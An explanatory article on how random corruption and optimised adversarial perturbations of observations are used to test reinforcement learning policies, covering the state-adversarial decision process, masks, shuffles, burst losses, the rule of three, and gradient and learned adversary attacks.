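# Random Corruption and Adversarial Perturbation in Tests of Reinforcement Learning Policies

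## What it means to disturb a policy's observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns what the program observes into an action. Such policies play video games, move robot limbs and drive vehicles. Their inputs come from cameras and other sensors. A lens can get dirty, a cable can work loose, a GPS position can drift, or someone can tamper with a sensor on purpose. Engineers therefore test a trained policy by disturbing its inputs and measuring how much reward it loses.

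A tester can corrupt a policy's observations at random, blanking or scrambling readings without regard to how the policy responds, or can search for the perturbation that harms the policy's performance most. People call the results of both tests "robustness", which is confusing because a policy can perform almost normally under random corruption and still fail badly under adversarial perturbation.

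In a simple example, a policy drives a warehouse cart to a loading bay. Ten times a second, it receives eight numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, on the left and on the right, the cart's speed, its heading, the angle of its front wheels, and the distance still to go. These numbers are the *observation*, which the policy converts into a steering and throttle command, the *action*. The cart earns a point for every metre it moves closer to the bay and loses fifty points if it hits a shelf. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the cart arrives, crashes or runs out of time, and the *return* is the total points from that run. Wheels slip and traffic varies, so the return differs between runs and testers report an average over several episodes. Some policies use only the latest observation, while others also use earlier ones from the same episode. Either kind may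 choose among actions at random.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Suppose the cart's left-hand sensor reports three metres of free space when a shelf stands thirty centimetres away. The fault changes one number the policy receives but nothing else in the warehouse. It does harm only if that number leads the policy to a worse action, such as a turn to the left. If the policy would have driven straight on with either reading, the fault is harmless.

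*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this separation as the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The new model adds a sixth part, $B$, which assigns to each state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of permitted false readings. At each step, an adversary $\nu$ picks a reading $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ chooses its action from $\hat{s}$. The next state and the reward then depend on that action and the true state $s$. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into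 a wall.

Zhang and colleagues also use the adversary to represent the worst sensor error that could occur within stated limits. Without limits, the adversary could replace any reading with any other, which would make the problem trivial. Zhang and colleagues usually take $B(s)$ to be a set of "neighbouring" states, such as all readings within a sensor's rated error. Because the model treats false readings as states, a blanked sensor fits it only if the blank, typically a zero, counts as a possible value of that sensor.

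Three other kinds of disturbance are often called "robust reinforcement learning" too, but fall outside this model. A change to *actions* leaves the reading correct but alters the command after the policy issues it, as when the cart's steering motor turns the wheels further than commanded. A change to *dynamics*, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor, alters how the world responds, and theorists study it as the "robust Markov decision process". An *opponent*, such as a second cart that blocks the aisle, acts in the world and changes the true state, so the observation changes too.

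### Two quantities

Write $s_t$ for the true state at step $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ for the reading that reaches the policy, and $r_t$ for the reward. A random test fixes a distribution $D(\cdot \mid s)$ over false readings for each true state and asks for the average return:

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \hat{s}_t \sim D(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t).$$

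An adversarial test fixes a perturbation set $B(s)$ and asks for the lowest expected return that any strategy inside the set can force:

$$J_B(\pi) = \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \hat{s}_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t) \text{ with } \hat{s}_t \in B(s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t).$$

*Corruption robustness* is how well $J_D$ compares with the return on clean observations, and *adversarial robustness* is how well $J_B$ compares with that same return. (Zhang and colleagues discount the rewards inside the sum; experimenters usually report the undiscounted total.) If $D$ only produces readings that lie inside $B$, then $J_B$ cannot be higher than $J_D$, because an adversary can also choose its readings by sampling from $D$. The average, $J_D$, gives little indication of how much lower $J_B$ is.

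With a fixed $D$ that draws a fresh reading at each step, the disturbed task is the familiar *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities link each true state to what the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues point out that such fixed probabilities cannot represent a worst case. The worst reading depends on the policy, so the adversary's choice changes when the policy does, whereas $D$ stays fixed.

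For a policy that uses only the current reading, the worst case is a well-defined number. Zhang and colleagues proved that the value of a fixed policy under its strongest adversary satisfies a recursive equation much like the one for ordinary policies, and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to that value. Testers can calculate it exactly on a small problem, but on a problem the size of a video game they have to search for a strong adversary instead. If a policy has memory, what it read earlier affects what it does now, so the minimum has to cover strategies that also take account of the past.

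Two small examples show how much a policy's worst-case return can differ from its return on clean readings. In a three-state problem that Zhang and colleagues constructed, the policy that is optimal on clean readings earns nothing when the adversary presents the wrong state each time. A policy that picks its actions at random does worse on clean readings, but the adversary cannot lower its return because it ignores the readings. A small gap between clean and worst-case return therefore does not by itself show that a policy is good. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed an optimal policy for a grid of squares with one target and several traps, then let an adversary shift the agent's reported position by a single square. The agent reached the target easily without the adversary but repeatedly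 hit a trap with it. The policy was a lookup table, so the failure cannot be due to the odd ways neural networks respond to small changes in their input.

The contrast between average and worst case came from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimiser to find barely visible changes that made classifiers err, and called the results "adversarial examples". They also tested random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 per cent, while optimised changes of roughly 0.06 reduced it to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a mathematical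 relation between a classifier's tolerance of random noise and its tolerance of the worst case. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the subject in early 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, presented adversarial examples to trained game-playing policies at test time, by their own account the first to do so. At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested random noise and optimised perturbations on the same policy for the video game Pong. Clear terminology came later. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrasted common corruptions with worst-case ones in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), and expressed both notions as formulas in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).

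The corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ is $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)]$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. This is the accuracy averaged over a family $C$ of corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. The classifier's adversarial robustness is $\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \Pr(f(x + \delta) = y)$, the accuracy under the worst added change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. Read literally, the second formula applies one $\delta$ to every image, although attackers normally tailor a new one to each. The formula for policies has to be explicit about this, because the decisions in an episode are connected and a false reading now affects which states the cart will be in later. The minimum in $J_B$ is therefore taken over whole strategies rather than single changes.

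Neither figure is meaningful without a stated $D$ or $B$. Kos and Song found that uniform random noise of strength 0.02 or less did little to their Pong policy, while noise of 0.05 or more severely degraded it, so whether that policy is robust to random noise depends on the strength. The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Huang and colleagues gave their attacks comparable budgets but varied whether the attacker could make a tiny change to every pixel or large changes to a few, and the large changes to a few pixels lowered the return most. For the cart, a policy may cope with a set that lets every sensor err by two per cent but not with one that lets a single sensor go blank, or the reverse. The form of $D$ matters in the same way. Blanking a random sensor afresh at each step differs from disabling one sensor for a whole run, even if the same share of readings goes missing. To describe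 the lasting fault, $D$ would have to cover entire sequences of readings.

"Holds up" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a policy's return on corrupted readings or to how much return the corruption takes away. Suppose one cart averages 100 points on clean readings and 80 on corrupted ones, while another averages 70 and 68. The first has the better corrupted return and the second has the smaller loss. Hendrycks and Dietterich encountered the same ambiguity with image classifiers and defined a separate measure for each meaning. Between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the later ResNet-50, they found that error on corrupted images fell by almost a quarter, but the amount of error added by the corruption changed negligibly. The improvement came mostly from ResNet-50 being better at classifying clean images.

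### Other meanings of "corruption"

In image classification, "corruption robustness" means average-case robustness. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) also calls it "statistical robustness" and argues that it should be clearly distinguished from adversarial robustness, since neither necessarily carries over to the other. The word "perturbation" is a less reliable guide to whether average-case or adversarial robustness is meant. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "perturbation robustness" for the stability of a classifier's answers under small changes that no adversary has chosen, which is also an average-case notion.

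In the theory of reinforcement learning, "corruption" has nearly the opposite meaning. It is adversarial by definition, and it affects the learning process. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that is still learning while an adversary dictates the rewards and transitions in some of its episodes. The agent does not know how many episodes the adversary controls. They may all come at the start, when standard algorithms do the exploring they depend on later. Performance is measured by *regret*, the reward that the learner forgoes compared with the best policy, and an algorithm is "corruption-robust" if its regret grows slowly with the amount of corruption $C$. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a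 regret bound that scales with $\sqrt{T} + C$ over $T$ rounds. Such bounds do not show how a finished policy responds to a false sensor reading.

"Corruption" has further meanings in *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed record of past behaviour. In *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), "corrupted" data means a dataset in which random actions have replaced 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the recorded ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and rewrites any fraction of it up to a limit below one half. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) uses both "random corruption" and "adversarial corruption", each applied to 30 per cent of a dataset. The random version adds uniform noise to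 recorded states, while the adversarial version shifts each selected state, within a small ball, to where a previously trained agent's value estimate is lowest.

That sounds much like $D$ and $B$, but the optimisation targets the earlier agent's estimates, not the algorithm under test. As expected, one standard algorithm averaged lower under adversarial corruption (22.5 points) than under random corruption (34.5), but a variant designed for corrupted data scored higher under adversarial corruption (38.2) than under random (34.0). "Adversarial" here describes how the experimenters made the noise, which does not necessarily produce the lowest score possible for noise of that size.

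*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful way to classify robustness studies, which is by when the corruption occurs. Studies of *test-time* robustness train on clean data and disturb the policy during evaluation. Studies of *training-time* robustness train on corrupted data and evaluate the policy without disturbance. Random masks, random shuffles and optimised perturbations of a trained policy's observations are all test-time corruption. The paper's own experiments use training-time corruption, even when they corrupt "online" data, because the agent interacts with an undamaged environment and the corruption is added afterwards to the stored data from which it learns. A policy can therefore be called "robust to observation corruption" without ever having received a false observation while acting.

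## Random masks and shuffles and what they measure

A tester who masks or shuffles observations at random has to decide which values to corrupt, how long the corruption lasts and, for a mask, what replaces the masked values. Each decision changes the distribution $D$, and therefore what the average return $J_D$ measures. The statement that a policy "tolerates 20 per cent dropout" doesn't specify any of these choices.

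The table lists the main variants. A *channel* is a stream of one kind of reading, such as the cart's left-hand distance sensor, or one layer of a grid-shaped observation, such as the layer that marks walls.

| Variant | What it destroys | What it preserves | Real fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the whole observation at isolated steps | Everything the sensors report at those steps | All readings before and after | A lost network packet, a dropped camera frame |
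| Mask single values, chosen afresh at each step | Those readings at that step | The other sensors, and the same sensor a moment later | A loose connector, electrical interference |
| Mask single values for a whole episode | Everything those sensors would have reported | The other sensors throughout | A dead sensor, a cut cable |
| Mask the whole observation for several steps running | All news of the world during the gap | Readings from before the gap, which go stale | A network outage, a blocked lens, a sensor that restarts |
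| Shuffle values within a channel | The position of each value, and its alignment with other channels | The values themselves, so also their average and spread | Scrambled image memory, data blocks in the wrong order |
| Shuffle values across channels at every step | Which sensor produced which value | The full set of values | Software that mixes up its message fields |
| Shuffle values across channels once per episode | The sensor order that the policy learned | All the information, under a fixed relabelling | Swapped cables, an update that reorders the inputs |

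### Masks

Blacking out observations at isolated steps has only a mild effect on a policy with memory. One missing observation leaves the cart's policy without new information for a tenth of a second, and its earlier information is still nearly right. A policy that uses only the latest observation acts on whatever the mask contains.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Robust Predictable Control*. They trained policies to earn reward while taking in as few bits of information as possible, which favours behaviour whose results the policy can predict. They then tested the policies on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, dropping each observation independently with probability $p$. They raised $p$ as far as 1, where the policy receives no observations. Their method replaced each missing observation with a prediction from the previous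 step. The two main rivals also used predictions, from models that Eysenbach and colleagues had added to ordinary policies. None of the methods had been trained with dropped observations. All scored about the same with nothing missing, but the compressed policies scored higher than the rest as more observations were dropped. Eysenbach and colleagues tested optimised perturbations in a separate experiment, which they labelled "adversarial robustness".

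Every method in that comparison could tell when an observation was missing, but a policy often cannot, so the fill value is part of the test. For example, if the tester sets the cart's left-hand distance reading to zero, the policy receives the same input as if a shelf were touching that side.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, used a gentler fill value for masked inputs when training a policy to control the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). At the start of each training episode, they masked each of 114 magnetic sensors with probability $p = 0.3$ and kept the same mask until the episode ended. They set the masked inputs to zero after rescaling, so zero stood for the sensor's average reading. They multiplied the remaining readings by $1/(1-p)$, about 1.43, to keep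 the overall signal at its usual strength. The policy received no input identifying the masked sensors.

The lasting mask matches how DIII-D runs. Operators inspect the sensors before each plasma shot and keep the list of unavailable ones unchanged until the shot ends. Sorokin and colleagues evaluated the policy on all 120 plasma shapes in their training set, using the list of sensors that had been broken in DIII-D sessions. They report that the policy performed close to one trained on exactly that list. Using a record of real faults is a better way to choose $D$ than picking a round number.

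A mask can also remove a whole kind of sensor. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), a team of agents lost its audio input and its success rate fell from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent. The paper attributes the small drop to a memory that carries forward an estimate of the target's location. A simpler network failed when half of its input suddenly became zero.

Gaps that last several steps need a distribution with memory. A common choice is the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which a communication link switches between a good state with few losses and a bad state with many. Suppose that at each step a good link turns bad with probability $\alpha$ and a bad link recovers with probability $\beta$. The link then spends a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of its time in the bad state, and each bad spell lasts $1/\beta$ steps on average. According to *DFTS2* (2021), a paper on a simulator for data sent over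 lossy networks, the model adequately fits packet loss observed on the Internet.

Suppose the cart drives at two metres a second and loses 20 per cent of its observations. If the losses are independent, the average gap lasts 1.25 steps and the cart travels 25 centimetres blind. If the link instead loses every observation in the bad state and none in the good one, with $\alpha = 0.0125$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the cart still loses 20 per cent, but the average gap lasts twenty steps and the cart travels four metres blind.

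Only a minority of tests seem to use bursts. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) used the Gilbert–Elliott model for an agent that acts on state updates sent from elsewhere. The link lost 1 per cent of packets in the good state and 40 or 70 per cent in the bad one, for an average loss of 4.5 or 7.5 per cent. *MEMBOT* (2025) reviewed earlier work on missing observations and found that few studies focused mainly on sensor dropout and that most did not model outages correlated in time.

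### Shuffles

A shuffle keeps all the values and changes only their order, so a policy cannot detect it by checking whether the numbers are plausible overall. Shuffling within a channel makes sense only if the channel has several values, as a camera image or a map does. Each of the cart's sensors gives one number, so a tester can only shuffle values between sensors. That may put a heading of 270 degrees into the slot for the distance to the nearest shelf, and no working distance sensor in the warehouse would send that value.

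How often the tester draws a new arrangement matters even more for shuffles than for masks. If the cart's left and right sensors change places at random at every step, the policy can no longer determine which side a shelf is on. A single permanent swap preserves all the information, so a policy with memory could in principle detect that steering left brings the "right-hand" shelf closer, although ordinary training doesn't teach it to check for this.

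Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, tested a shuffle of this harmless-looking kind. A single transformer, a type of neural network that reads its input as an ordered list, controlled three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. Before each episode, Thakur and Singhal put the agents' observations in a random new order, and they sent each resulting action back to the agent it belonged to. Nothing about the physical situation had changed. Even so, the action that the network rated highest changed in 49.8 per cent of cases on average, because the network had learned to tie behaviour to positions in the list. (Some networks ignore input order by design, and this shuffle cannot affect them.)

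Thakur and Singhal then added a training penalty for sensitivity to order. Disagreement fell to 19.6 per cent, but the share of steps at which all three agents chose the same action rose from 18.7 to 73.9 per cent. In a single training run with four agents and the same penalty, disagreement fell to zero because every agent chose the same action at every step, so it made no difference which agent received which output. A policy can therefore do well on a shuffle test by ignoring distinctions that the task depends on, so the tester also has to check the return and the variety of actions.

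Some shuffles instead test whether a model uses its inputs. Researchers who build *world models*, which predict what will happen after a robot acts, often swap the recorded actions between examples and check that the predictions get worse. If accuracy collapses, the model was using the actions. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out that this swap destroys the information in the actions, whereas a relabelling preserves it. The collapse therefore does not show whether the model would give the same prediction for the same actions in another format. A large drop in a policy's return under a destructive shuffle is similarly ambiguous, because the policy may be fragile or may just be making proper use of its sensors.

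### The PIP corruption test

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested one policy with both a mask and a shuffle in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their agent, PIP, plays a cooperative cooking game with partners it has not played with before. It sees only a 7-by-7 window of the kitchen around itself, so the partner is often out of view. Part of its network keeps an estimate of where the partner is and what it will probably do next.

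The corruption test took place in Open, one of the game's four kitchen layouts, without further training. Yang and colleagues used 12 held-out partners, which they had selected from 24 candidates for the variety of their behaviour. Their standard protocol has PIP play five episodes with each partner in each of two starting roles, or 120 episodes per evaluation. They raised a corruption rate $r$ from 0 to 0.2 under two random processes:

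- *Blackout* masks the entire observation with probability $r$ at each step.
- *Per-channel shuffling* selects each channel independently with probability $r$ and rearranges its values within the window. A layer that marks the partner's position would still show one partner, but probably in the wrong square.

PIP's average return on clean observations was 249.0, with a standard error of 12.2. At $r = 0.2$ it fell to 207.1 under blackout (a 17 per cent loss) and 187.8 under shuffling (25 per cent). The decline was gradual in both cases.

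These results don't establish that shuffling is the harsher fault, because $r$ measures different things in the two processes. At $r = 0.2$ the blackout leaves 80 per cent of steps untouched, whereas shuffling a ten-channel observation at the same rate would damage at least one channel at 89 per cent of steps ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The difference of 19.3 points is also only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 17 if the corrupted averages are about as uncertain as the clean one.

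Yang and colleagues compared these results with GAMMA, an earlier method that averaged 163.3 with a standard error of 10.6. They ran GAMMA only on clean observations, which presumably gave it an advantage, since corruption would have lowered its score too. PIP still scored higher, but the comparison does not show which agent loses less to corruption. PIP's lead under shuffling was also small, at 24.5 points, or about one and a half standard errors on the same assumption as before.

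The random blackouts were also short. When each step has an independent 20 per cent chance of a blackout, a run of ten or more blank steps occurs about once in 5,000 episodes, assuming the 2,400-step episodes that Yang and colleagues used in training. The test therefore measures how well a policy handles flickering sensors but provides almost no information about how it handles longer outages.

Yang and colleagues describe the test accurately. They call it "robustness to observation corruption" and present its two processes as models of intermittent sensor loss and of scrambling within one type of input. They do not call the test adversarial, a word they use elsewhere in the paper for GOAT, a rival method that trains an adversary to generate difficult partners.

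The definition of the rate is a problem in other studies too. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports success rates that look stable on a set of hard robot-arm tasks, at 48.4, 46.6 and 46.2 per cent for $p = 0.35$, 0.50 and 0.70. The paper defines $p$ as the probability that an attempt at the task has missing observations, yet it also describes observations as "missing most of the time". By the definition, 30 per cent of attempts at $p = 0.70$ would have no missing observations.

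### Averages, standard errors and the rule of three

A random test produces a sample of returns $R_1, \dots, R_n$, one from each episode. Their mean estimates $J_D$, and the standard error gives the precision of the estimate:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the returns. The range $\bar{R} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. For PIP on clean observations it runs from about 225 to 273. Four times as many episodes would halve its width.

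The formula assumes independent episodes. Ten episodes with the same partner are likely to resemble each other, so 120 episodes with 12 partners can contain less information than 120 episodes with 120 partners. Since Yang and colleagues picked the partners for variety, the average describes that pool, not a random sample of all the partners PIP might be paired with.

Rare disasters are also hard to detect from an average. If PIP had scored zero instead of 249 in one of its 120 clean episodes, its average would have dropped by about two points, well within the standard error. A tester who cares about crashes should define failure in advance and count failures separately.

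Suppose the count is zero. The failure rate need not be zero, but there is a simple upper limit on it. If a policy fails with probability $q$ in each episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for $q$:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. This gives the *rule of three*: if $n$ independent episodes contain no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence.

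For $n = 1{,}000$ the rule gives 0.3 per cent, and the exact formula gives 0.299 per cent. A cart that completes a thousand randomly corrupted runs without a crash may still have a crash rate as high as three in a thousand. At that rate, a warehouse with 10,000 such runs a day would have about thirty crashes a day. To lower the limit to one crash in 100,000 runs, the tester would need about 300,000 runs without a crash.

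The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were 0.3 per cent or higher, a thousand episodes with no failures would occur at most one time in twenty. The episodes counted must be independent. If a tester draws ten sensor masks and runs each of them a hundred times, there are a thousand episodes but only ten draws from the distribution of masks. For the share of masks that reliably cause a crash, $n$ is therefore 10, and the exact limit is 26 per cent. Counting steps instead of episodes inflates $n$ in the same way. The limit also applies only to faults drawn from $D$.

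### Choosing the distribution

For many faults, the average under a distribution is what an operator needs to know. A radio link does not drop packets because the policy is about to make a mistake. A loose connector has no information about the policy either. An operator who expects such faults wants to know how much performance they will cost over a year, and $J_D$ answers that if $D$ resembles the real faults. (An attacker who picks which packets to drop is another matter.)

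Corruption can be random in this sense and still be uneven or depend on the surroundings. The cart's link may fail mostly behind metal shelving, where the cart most needs to see. A tester who spreads the same number of losses evenly over the warehouse would probably overestimate the policy's performance.

Correlation between sensors matters for the same reason. Sorokin and colleagues trained with independent masks that hid each sensor with probability 0.3, so about 34 of the 114 sensors went missing in a typical episode. If ten particular sensors shared a cable, cutting it would disable all ten at once, but the chance that an independent mask would hide all ten is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

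*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) directly compares independent and bursty losses at the same average rate, for messages between agents instead of sensor readings. One of the methods sends each message twice. When 80 per cent of messages are lost independently, both copies are lost 64 per cent of the time. The bursty link loses 95 per cent of messages in its bad state and 2 per cent in its good one, so if the link is in the same state for both copies, both are lost about 76 per cent of the time. Agents using this method completed 17.5 per cent of their waypoints with bursty losses, against 21.9 per cent with independent ones. Agents that sent each message once hardly differed at that loss rate (8.3 against 10.0 per cent), and at 40 per cent loss they did slightly better with bursts (58.3 against 55.0). The bursty test had only 30 episodes, so small differences like these could be chance. The result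 for duplicated messages is clearer because there is a mechanism to explain it. A design that relies on losses being independent looks better in a test where they are.

Choosing the wrong type of fault can distort a test more than choosing the wrong timing. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) tested a model that estimates conditions in parts of nuclear equipment that sensors cannot reach. The model is not a reinforcement learning policy, but it takes sensor readings as input and the faults are the same. Under noise correlated in time, the average error of every output stayed below 3 per cent. When the researchers zeroed a random 10 per cent of the inputs, the error in the pressure estimate was 13.0 per cent, so testing with noise alone would have understated it by a factor of more than four.

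*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than sixty tasks for robust reinforcement learning. Its "random disturbance" mode adds Gaussian or uniform noise by default, so a good score in that default mode is not evidence of robustness to masks or shuffles. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which re-examines some of the benchmark's results, warns that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to others, even within one component such as the observations.

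## Optimised perturbation and how far a search can be trusted

An adversarial test needs the perturbation strategy that lowers a policy's return the most. Except on toy problems, testers can't try every strategy in the perturbation set, so they search for a harmful one. The simplest searches look for a false reading that changes the policy's next action, and stronger ones plan over the whole episode. Any of these searches can miss the worst case, and testers are most likely to overlook this when the policy appears robust.

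### Gradient attacks

Most searches start from the policy network's gradient, the rate at which each output changes with each input. A tester who has the network's parameters can calculate it directly.

Suppose the warehouse cart steers left when a score is above zero and right when it is below. The score is −0.25, so the cart is steering right, correctly avoiding a shelf on its left. With the readings rescaled to a common range, the score rises by 0.8 per unit of left-hand distance, falls by 0.6 per unit of right-hand distance, and rises by 0.1 per unit of heading. The other readings have no effect. An attacker who can change every reading by up to 0.2 raises the score most by increasing the left-hand distance and the heading by 0.2 and reducing the right-hand distance by 0.2. This adds 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.30 to the score, bringing it to 0.05, and the cart turns into the shelf.

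This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. For a budget $\epsilon$ on each reading and a measure of harm $L$, it sets

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s} L(s)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every reading with a nonzero slope moves by the full budget. A common choice for $L$ is $-\log \pi(a^* \mid \hat{s})$, where $a^*$ is the action the policy makes most likely given the clean readings. Raising $L$ makes that action less likely.

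A single step of this kind can be enough to make a policy fail. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested four simulated robots that share one policy and have to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without colliding. Each robot sees a small window of the grid, in which a 1 marks an obstacle, another robot or a hint towards the goal, and a 0 marks its absence. On clean observations, 95.8 per cent of the robots reached their goals. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.2 reduced this to 2.5 per cent, although it could only lower a 1 to 0.8 or raise a 0 to 0.2.

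FGSM finds the exact worst reading in the cart example because the score there is a straight-line function of the readings. In a real network the slopes change as the readings move, so one long step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes $K$ shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\hat{s}^{\,k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\Big(\hat{s}^{\,k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(\hat{s}^{\,k})\big)\Big).$$

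The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}$ moves any reading outside the perturbation set back to the nearest permitted value. Ahmed starts from a random point within the permitted range and uses steps of size $2\epsilon/K$, so that $K$ steps are just enough to cross it. Different starting points can lead to different results, so testers often run PGD several times and keep the most harmful result. If a single start has a 30 per cent chance of finding a change that flips the action, five independent starts have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one.

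### Changing the action and lowering the value

Neither method distinguishes a harmless change of action from a disastrous one. The *maximal action difference* attack, or MAD, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, has the same weakness. It looks for the permitted reading that changes the policy's action probabilities most:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

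$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The divergence is at its minimum at the true reading, so its gradient there is zero and a plain gradient search starting from that point never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

Zhang and colleagues' second attack, *Robust Sarsa*, uses an estimate of the action-value function $Q(s, a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in true state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The attack searches for a false reading $\hat{s}$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$. The first argument must remain the true state because the false reading doesn't change the state in which the agent acts. An earlier value-based attack by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) used the false reading for both arguments, and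 Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

Many training algorithms do not produce a $Q$ function, so Robust Sarsa learns one from runs of the trained policy. It also penalises large changes in $Q$ for small changes in the action, because they can point the search in the wrong direction.

The two attacks can give very different results for the same policy. On Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot from the dropped-observation tests, a standard policy averaged 4,620 points on clean readings. It averaged 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa with the same budget, so the largest change in action was evidently not the one that lowered the score most.

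Robust Sarsa still chooses each false reading as if it were the last, because its $Q$ function describes a policy that receives correct readings from the next step on. An attacker who can interfere at every step might do more damage by causing only a small loss of reward now to set up a larger one later.

### The adversary as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is designed to plan ahead for reward, so a tester can use it to train the attacker. Zhang and colleagues provided the theoretical basis in 2020, when they proved that for a fixed policy $\pi$ that uses only the current reading, finding the best adversary is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. They turned this lemma into a practical attack in their 2021 follow-up.

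From the adversary's side, the tested policy is just part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state $s$, and its "action" is the false reading $\hat{s}$ that it presents. The policy responds to $\hat{s}$, the world moves on, and the chance of each next state is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The adversary's reward is the policy's expected reward with the sign reversed:

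$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\,\frac{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s, a, s')}{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)} \qquad \text{for } \hat{s} \in B(s).$$

The fraction averages the policy's reward over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$. An adversary that picks a reading outside $B(s)$ receives a large negative constant instead, so the best adversary never does. In the warehouse, when the cart hits a shelf, it loses fifty points and the adversary gains fifty. An adversary that maximises its own total reward therefore minimises the cart's return.

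When the new decision process is too large to solve exactly, the tester trains a neural network to play the adversary. The loop that Zhang and colleagues used runs as follows:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$.
2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips the result so that it lies in $B(s)$.
3. The tested policy receives this false reading and acts.
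4. The simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next true state $s'$. The program stores $s$, $\Delta$, $-r$ and $s'$.
5. After a batch of steps, a standard training algorithm adjusts the adversary's network to earn more. The tested policy stays fixed, and the loop starts again.

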